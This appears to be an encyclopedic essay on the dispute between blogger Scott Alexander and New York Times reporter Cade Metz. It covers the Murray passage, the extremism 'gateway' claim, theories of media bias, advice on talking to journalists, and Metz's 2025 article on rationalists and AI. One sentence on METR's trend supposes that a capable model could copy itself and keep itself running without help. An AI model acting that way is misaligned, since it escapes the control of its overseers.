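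These replies are right about the passage. Metz could have written the same two sentences about someone who agreed with Murray on basic income and thought him entirely wrong about race, and readers would have drawn the same conclusion. That conclusion was somewhere near the truth in Alexander's case, but this is no reason to trust the method. One commenter fairly pointed out that Alexander's rebuttal used a similar method. Alexander explained the context of the two posts and let readers infer that the suspicion was baseless, without saying what he believed. He had more excuse for holding back than a newspaper does, since he could have lost friends and patients by answering, and he gave a fuller answer that same month. But someone who read only the rebuttal would also have been left with too simple a picture.

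### The gateway

The article's larger suggestion was that the blog led people towards extremism. Near the end of The New York Times' *Silicon Valley's Safe Space* (2021), Metz quoted Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist in Lausanne who studies social networks. Ribeiro worried that communities like this one were letting extreme views trickle into the technology world, and said they give "a platform to people who hold more extreme views". Sam Altman told Metz that he had "some empathy" for such concerns, but that people need somewhere to debate ideas.

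Metz also spoke to Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox who thought the charge unfair. He wrote that he had promised her rigor and fairness, but that "she felt that discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair". She supposedly told him he needed to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". This makes her sound as if she wanted the critics left out unless a reporter could meet an impossible standard.

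Piper remembers it differently. She told ZMD she had said she "wasn't a huge fan of 'both sides' journalism", in which a reporter finds one person with each opinion and stops there, and that journalists have a duty to work out what is true. They were discussing whether the blog was a gateway to right-wing extremism, and she suggested that Metz look at its annual reader surveys, at surveys of other populations, or at traffic to right-wing sites. Metz maintains that his paraphrase was accurate, that he checked everything with her before publication, and that she objected only afterwards. In both accounts she asked for statistics, but Metz left out what they were for. Without that context, a practical suggestion about one factual claim sounds like an eccentric demand.

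The surveys couldn't have settled the matter by themselves. Respondents were volunteers, and readers ashamed of their views could have skipped the surveys or lied. More importantly, a single survey shows only what readers believe at the time. To find out whether the blog moved people to the right, Metz would have needed to know what they thought before they found it, and how similar people who never read it had changed over the same years. Piper's suggestion of looking at other populations would have helped a little with the comparison.

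Aaronson argued that the blog could also be an "off-ramp". Someone who discovers that respectable sources are wrong about one thing may decide that they are wrong about everything, and Alexander showed such people how to take each question separately. Aaronson wrote that Alexander had also talked some of his readers out of voting for Donald Trump, and that he could do so because he gave right-wing views a patient hearing. Aaronson says that he discussed this with Metz many times and that none of it reached the article. The number of voters Alexander dissuaded is unknown, though, and neither this anecdote nor Ribeiro's worry shows which way most readers moved.

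The critics don't agree about how many extremists there were. Soave says Metz came nowhere near proving his claim that the blog's voices included white supremacists and neo-fascists. Noah Smith, in a long attack on the article published on his blog Noahpinion (2021), assumes there were Nazis in the comments and thinks Alexander should have banned them long ago. He objects that he saw no evidence of their ideas taking root among the rationalists, let alone in the technology industry.

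Smith estimates the blog's reach among the San Francisco Bay Area's roughly 387,000 technology workers. Even if the blog had four times as many regular readers as its 2020 survey had respondents, and all of them worked in technology there, they would make up only 8.3% of that workforce. He also cites figures showing that the internet industry gave 92% of its political donations to Democrats in 2020, which suggests that if the blog was spreading right-wing ideas through Silicon Valley, it had little success.

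These figures are good evidence about ordinary employees, but Metz was mostly writing about the people who run the companies, and a few of them can matter more than thousands of engineers. Newcomer makes this objection, arguing that most rank-and-file workers may well be standard Democrats, but nobody had a clear answer about where leaders such as Marc Andreessen and Peter Thiel stood on liberal democracy, so it was "not crazy" to look for one in a blog that such people read. Smith admits that Altman and Paul Graham were big fans, but asks for more evidence that the blog influenced them. Metz showed that powerful people read and praised it, but not that it changed what any of them thought, which is a large gap in a story about a gateway.

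### Reasons to be kinder to the article

Wilkinson knew many people in the community and found the article neither very illuminating nor especially objectionable. He asks its critics to imagine June 2020 from Metz's side. Metz set out to write an ordinary story, but its subject deleted his own website and strangers posted Metz's address and phone number online. Wilkinson thinks any reporter would then wonder what Alexander was afraid people would find. On Wilkinson's account, Metz brought up Murray, the feminists and the neoreactionaries because Alexander dreaded his patients and employer connecting him with them. The newspaper's rules didn't let Metz speculate about motives, so he set out the facts and let readers draw their own conclusions.

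Wilkinson calls this reconstruction "sheer speculation", but it is a sensible account of why a fair-minded reporter might have chosen those topics. It is a weaker defence of how Metz handled them. A reporter who wants readers to draw their own conclusion has to give them the facts they need, and the Murray passage left out what the two men had agreed about.

Spiers thinks the article did convey why people found the blog compelling, and that fans missed this because they noticed only the parts they disliked. She also disputes Alexander's claim that women are scarce in technology because girls lose interest by high school. She argues that girls don't just get bored but are pushed away by peer pressure, a lack of role models and harsher punishment for failure, and that Alexander's readers tend to discount such explanations. Whether or not she is right, she quotes an opinion he holds and gives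 her reasons against it. Metz could have treated Murray in the same way.

### The New Yorker's version

The blog's readers might have hated any article that criticised them. "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media", published in The New Yorker in July 2020, offers a partial test of this. Gideon Lewis-Kraus (2020) described a subculture with "its own jargon, inside jokes, and pantheon of heroes", and said Alexander had an "almost fastidious commitment to civil discourse". He also criticised the protest, calling it "ludicrous" to imagine anyone senior at the Times ordering a reporter to take down a niche blogger. He observed that people who study cognitive bias had seen a sinister pattern in a series of accidents.

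Many of them liked Lewis-Kraus's article anyway. ZMD told Metz that he and others he had talked to thought it was much fairer than the Times article, and that they felt the same about a later New Yorker piece, Andrew Marantz's "Among the AI Doomsayers". Aaronson also preferred Lewis-Kraus's article to the Times one, partly because it quoted Alexander at enough length for readers to hear what he sounded like, whereas Metz never quoted a few uninterrupted sentences from him.

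So the readers' objection to Metz wasn't just a dislike of scrutiny. The test is limited, though, because Lewis-Kraus mixed his criticism with a good deal of admiration, and his article came out just after the blog went offline, when its readers may have been grateful for any sympathy. People can also accept being called paranoid and still object when a reporter asks about race.

Metz told ZMD, "I didn't think The New Yorker was fair to my point of view." ZMD answered, "Well, there you go," and didn't ask what he thought was unfair.

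## How the affair shaped distrust of the press

People who think the 2021 article was unfair disagree about the reason, so they give different advice about dealing with reporters. Some think the Times took revenge, and they advise everyone to avoid the paper or find a way to deter revenge. Others think a busy reporter forced an unfamiliar group into a familiar story, and they suggest looking for reporters who know the subject.

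### Revenge, habit or policy

Alexander believed that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. People "in the know" had warned him that the newspaper would publish something as negative as possible once it had an excuse, and the article came out soon after he started blogging again. He asked readers to leave Metz alone, because he suspected that the Times had pressured Metz into writing the article.

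Alexander didn't name these people or explain how they knew, so others have little reason to rely on their warning. The timing can also be explained more simply: Alexander had just published his own surname, which ended the dispute that was delaying the article. Someone was still requesting interviews in August 2020, while Alexander was keeping fairly quiet, so the Times had probably never dropped the story. Metz also doesn't seem to have written the article against his will. He told ZMD in 2024 that he had tried hard to give an accurate view, and added, "I feel like I succeeded."

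Spiers finds the revenge theory implausible. In 17 years as a journalist, she only once saw anyone assign a piece intended to be negative, and that was a tiny celebrity item at a tabloid owned by Rupert Murdoch. When Jared Kushner, her boss at The New York Observer, asked her for hit pieces, she refused. She says reporters and editors at the Times weren't thinking about Alexander at all. Her experience is good evidence of how editors usually behave, but this case was unusual. Alexander's readers had flooded an editor's inbox and cancelled subscriptions, so some people at the Times had been thinking about him. Resentment can also affect an article without anyone ordering a hit piece.

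Greer's explanation in The Scholar's Stage is framing, which doesn't require a grudge. A reporter simplifies a subject while investigating it, by choosing whom to ask and what to look for, and again while writing, because most of what he learned won't fit on the page. Greer says nobody can avoid this, but it goes wrong when a reporter sticks to a frame that doesn't suit the subject. Someone who thinks of every internet subculture in terms of Gamergate, the 2014 harassment campaign against women in video games, will keep finding resemblances to it. Greer thought the Times had made such mistakes more likely by deciding, around 2019, to look for people and ideas that worsen racial and gender inequality in America. That would help explain how a story about face masks turned into one about Murray and feminism.

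Greer's best evidence is a 2016 article by Michael Cieply, who became the newspaper's film editor in 2004. Cieply was shocked to find reporters scrambling to match their stories to what the staff called "the narrative", which editors sometimes asked them to plan a year ahead. He once heard a reporter tell a contact that an editor needed someone to say a particular thing, then ask if the contact could say it. But Cieply was describing other desks, mostly long before 2021.

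A man Metz quoted in the article replied to Greer that a piece can be dishonest without being a vendetta. Metz had put his own sentence about white supremacists and neo-fascists between two quotations from this man, so a careless reader might take it for a paraphrase of him. The man agreed that Metz hadn't tried to make Alexander look as bad as possible, since the article also included praise, but he thought Metz had deliberately made Alexander look worse than the evidence supported.

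In a November 2022 Twitter thread listed on the recommendation site upcarta, the political commentator Matthew Yglesias wrote that the Times had "made a weird editorial decision with its tech coverage" a few years earlier. He blamed the newspaper's management, who he said had decided that the technology industry was a centre of power and needed humbling, so the newspaper stopped covering it as an ordinary business.

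Piper supported him, and later explained why on Patrick McKenzie's podcast, in the episode *Reporting on tech with Kelsey Piper*. A couple of people who had recently left the Times had told her they understood that the newspaper meant to hold technology companies to account, and that reporters should look for things to hold them to account for. She had considered whether they were just disgruntled, but she respected their judgment. Others at the Times told her that they had never felt such pressure and would be outraged if they did, so she limited the claim to some departments and contexts.

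This is better evidence than Alexander or Greer had, because it comes from people who had recently worked there. It is still second-hand, and neither speaker is neutral. Piper had fallen out with Metz over how he paraphrased her, and McKenzie used to work in communications at Stripe. Such a policy would explain why Metz's article dwelt on the blog's powerful readers. It fits less well with the "mostly positive piece" he described in June 2020, when the policy may already have been in force. A commenter under ZMD's second interview asked whether ZMD had ever put the claim to Metz, but it doesn't come up in either published transcript.

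Greer's account needs the fewest assumptions, and it can accommodate an editorial policy, which would just be a frame set by editors. His remedy is surprisingly combative for someone who sees no malice. He compares it to the nuclear "balance of terror". Because a Times reporter can decide what people find when they look someone up, he argues that communities should make careless reporting painful, for instance with a torrent of angry emails. This might make reporters more careful, but it might also convince them that their subjects have something to hide, as Wilkinson supposes happened to Metz.

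### Reading a source you don't trust

Alexander's later advice to readers was milder than his theory about the Times. *Bounded Distrust* (2022) argues that readers can still learn a lot from a source they distrust if they know which kinds of lies it won't tell. Alexander imagines a liberal like himself, who distrusts Fox News, watching it at an airport. The channel reports that a gunman has shot twenty people at Yankee Stadium, shows live footage of the crowd running, and then shows a press conference where the police say they have arrested a Saudi immigrant. Alexander would believe all of it. Fox may slant its coverage, but inventing a massacre or faking a police statement would go far beyond anything he has known it to do, and might get it shut down.

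That December he went further in "The Media Very Rarely Lies", and a week later he answered objections in "Sorry, I Still Think I Am Right About The Media Very Rarely Lying". He argued that outlets as different as the Times and the conspiracy site Infowars seldom invent facts, but mislead people by choosing true ones and leaving out the context. Commenters objected that Infowars had called the Sandy Hook school shooting a hoax. Alexander looked up one of its articles and found that it relied on a real FBI report listing no murders in the town that year. The report left out the shooting because it counted only local police cases, and the state police had investigated it. This explains the article well but doesn't answer the whole objection, because one commenter had also pointed out that Infowars lost a $965 million defamation verdict for claiming, among other things, that the bereaved parents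 were actors.

Alexander's method works well on the Murray passage. A reader can be confident that the post exists and that Alexander aligns himself with Murray in it, because a reporter who made that up would be in serious trouble. The reader should then wonder why Metz doesn't say what the two men agreed on.

Alexander's method depends on knowing the current rules. In his reply, *On Bounded Distrust*, Mowshowitz argued that Alexander's rules largely held in 1995 and that someone could reasonably have believed in them in 2015, but that they were out of date by 2022. Alexander admits that relying on them is "playing with fire", and that people who can't work them out may be safer trusting nobody. The method also does little for the person a story is about, who can't make a few million other readers apply it.

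### Whether to talk to them

ZMD met Metz in February 2024 at a protest held by Pause AI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI. He told Metz that people in his circles say "Don't talk to journalists." When he later mentioned the meeting to friends, some corrected him, saying that it made sense to talk to journalists but not to Metz, whom they considered "unusually hostile and untrustworthy". The affair supports their advice much better than it supports the general rule, because it is mostly evidence about one reporter and one newspaper.

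ZMD talks to Metz anyway. He takes free speech seriously enough to risk being quoted out of context, and their meetings are on the record for both of them, so he can publish what Metz says too. Piper didn't have that partial protection when she and Metz remembered a phone call differently. One commenter thought ZMD was making a mistake, because Metz can only do his job if people keep talking to him, and ZMD was teaching him how to argue with rationalists. Another, who had spoken to Metz in 2020, found talking to him "frustrating and pointless" but not dangerous. Aaronson considered the article a hit piece, but wrote that February that he would keep talking to journalists, including Metz if Metz was still willing.

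A reporter who had covered AI for more than a year wrote *How to Talk to Journalists*, a practical guide for people in AI safety, after finding that LessWrong's usual advice on the subject was "Don't." The guide quotes the writer Nathan Young, who deals with journalists as "a cross between hostile witnesses and demonic lawyers". Its most important advice is to agree on terms before saying anything sensitive, because everything is on the record until the reporter agrees otherwise. Because phrases like "off the record" are ambiguous, the guide suggests asking who the reporter will attribute the information to and whether they will quote or paraphrase it. The Centre for Effective Altruism gives similar warnings on the EA Forum, advising people not to give interviews at social events but to reply promptly and offer another time.

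The guide also suggests asking what the reporter's angle is. That is sensible, but it wouldn't have protected Alexander, because the angle changed after Metz told him what it was.

In a companion post from around November 2025, *Why Talk to Journalists*, the same reporter argues that if safety researchers keep quiet, company press officers and other less scrupulous sources will shape the coverage. A single quotation can make a difference, as when an anonymous former OpenAI employee, quoted in CNN's report on a suicide that involved ChatGPT, connected the death to the race between AI companies. The reporter adds that talking can be worthwhile even if the article misquotes you. That may be true for the cause, but most of the harm falls on the person misquoted.

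Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of AI, is more relaxed still. In *talking to journalists* she says that people around her commonly see reporters as dishonourable and dangerous, but she talks to them as much as possible and says what she thinks. She has talked to perhaps hundreds and recalls about two cases where the coverage felt unfair or unfriendly. She doesn't know whether others should do the same. Reporters may be cooperative with her because they want to hear about her surveys, or she may mind bad coverage less than others do. She also says she might feel differently if she had more to hide, as Alexander did when he saw patients under another name.

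### The 2025 article

ZMD's second interview with Metz tested whether talking to him helps. Metz's August 2025 article covered Lighthaven and the Secular Solstice, a winter ceremony that rationalists hold. It said that whether the rationalists were right or wrong in their "near-religious concerns about A.I.," the technology industry was reckoning with their beliefs. ZMD asked why Metz had included "near-religious," since "their concerns about AI" would have been perfectly informative. Metz answered that he writes for lay readers, and that people in the community use the same language or stronger.

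ZMD liked the audio commentary even less. In it, Metz said that many people in Silicon Valley expect AI to match the human brain soon, although there is "no hard evidence that will happen", and he called this "an argument based on faith". ZMD objected that these people had written hundreds of thousands of words explaining their reasons. He did not mind a reporter disagreeing with the reasons, quoting experts who did, or thinking the writers were fooling themselves, but he considered an uncertain argument different from a leap of faith. Metz replied, "I didn't say that," though he had called it a leap of faith a few moments earlier. He kept repeating that "we don't know how to get there".

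That point is true, and readers ought to hear it, but it doesn't show that the forecast is based on faith. An epidemiologist who sees cases doubling every week can predict that the hospitals will fill up without knowing who will infect whom. She may be wrong, because epidemics often slow down, but she has evidence.

ZMD had in mind a trend found by the research group METR. The length of the tasks that AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would take to do them, was doubling about every seven months. A model that could do a month's work might be able to copy itself and keep itself running without help. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, that these trend lines are "logarithmic, they're not exponential", and that METR had also found that AI slows programmers down.

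Metz was right that trends can stop. The study of programmers is less relevant than it sounds, because a tool can slow down an expert who uses it and still complete increasingly long tasks on its own. His last claim is wrong about METR's trend, because anything that doubles every seven months is growing exponentially and looks like a straight line only on a logarithmic scale. ZMD called this "an important point" and moved on. The trend has since continued, with METR measuring longer task lengths for models released later in 2025. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

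ZMD then brought up Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, a story Metz broke. Hinton has put his own impression of the existential threat at more than 50%, and ZMD pointed out that he clearly hadn't got the idea from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction. Metz said he had challenged Hinton on much of this, and many of Hinton's students, who are also experts, disagree with Hinton.

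This helps ZMD more than Metz. If well-informed people disagree, the question is open, and a reporter has no reason to say that only one side relies on faith. Still, Hinton's opinion doesn't refute everything Metz said. Rationalists could have done a lot to spread an idea that some scientists reached independently, and Metz insisted that readers need to know about the community that "has driven a lot of what is happening here".

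Some commenters who disliked the article agreed with him about that. One wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all owe something to an internet ideology most people have never heard of, and that the public deserves to hear about it. Someone replied that this was a legitimate story, but that Metz wouldn't accept that the truth of the ideas was part of it. Another commenter suggested that religious Times readers might not hear "near-religious" as an insult, and might take it to mean that the concern is morally demanding or about the end of the world. The commenter added that this makes the phrase useful to a reporter who wants to needle rationalists while looking fair to everyone else.

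Comparing the rationalists to a religion isn't necessarily hostile. Greer wrote sympathetically in 2021 that they were trying to provide the community and meaning that other people find at church, and they hold a solstice ceremony, so a reporter can fairly mention the resemblance. But a community can resemble a church and still have evidence for what it says about AI. In 2025, Metz treated the resemblance as a reason to doubt those claims, much as he had earlier moved from Murray's views on basic income to Murray's views on race. This is some evidence against the theory that the earlier article was revenge, because his writing had a similar fault when there was no dispute over a surname.

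Metz told ZMD in 2024 that conversations like theirs helped him represent people's views properly. ZMD thought the 2025 article was worse than he had expected, so the first conversation doesn't seem to have helped much. The second conversation did get a more careful version of Metz's view into print. ZMD told Metz that the article would have been great if it had included what Metz had just said about trend lines.

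### Did the affair cause the distrust?

People in the community remember the affair. *Why Talk to Journalists* tells readers who are afraid of being misquoted that they have "probably over-indexed on the Cade Metz incident", and says that rationalists are very suspicious of journalists. This is one reporter's impression, though that reporter talks to safety researchers for a living.

It also matches a prediction that Zvi (2020) made in *New York Times, Please Do Not Threaten The Safety of Scott Alexander*, the day after Alexander deleted his blog. Zvi warned the newspaper that it would create "large-scale permanent hostility to reporters in general", because so many of the best bloggers read Slate Star Codex. In a letter posted under Zvi's, a reader described mainstream journalism as important and relatively unbiased, but said they would stop seeing the Times that way if it went ahead.

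Many people already distrusted the press before the affair. Rationalists were expecting a takedown in June 2020, before they knew that the article would include Alexander's surname. Alexander says that people writing "hatchet jobs" were using his Voldemort line against him by 2017. The technology industry had its own quarrels with the press. A technology billionaire had spent $10 million to put Gawker, which Spiers co-founded, out of business. McKenzie thinks relations broke down over the coverage of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy accused of misusing Facebook data to influence American voters, because people in the industry considered the story wrong and couldn't get reporters to drop it. Piper puts more weight on falling advertising revenue, which left fewer reporters with time to learn about technology, and on social media, which let companies reach the public without them.

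Distrust of the press has had other causes since. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, effective altruists received a lot of hostile coverage because its founder had been one of their best-known donors. People who work on AI may also keep quiet for reasons unrelated to trust. Piper reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told departing employees they would lose their vested equity, often worth a lot of money, unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company.

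No published survey seems to have measured how far rationalists or safety researchers trusted journalists both before 2020 and afterwards, so nobody can say how much of today's wariness began with Metz. The affair probably did more to give an existing suspicion a name and a standard example than to create it. The friends who told ZMD to avoid Metz had no objection to other reporters, which suggests that the affair led some people to distrust mainly Metz rather than the press in general.

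Many people in AI safety also want more coverage. *Keep Making AI Safety News*, a post on the EA Forum, urges them to accept any invitation and says that avoiding antagonistic reporters matters much less than staying in the news. A reporter wrote *How to Talk to Journalists* because several people working in AI safety had asked for advice on dealing with the press.
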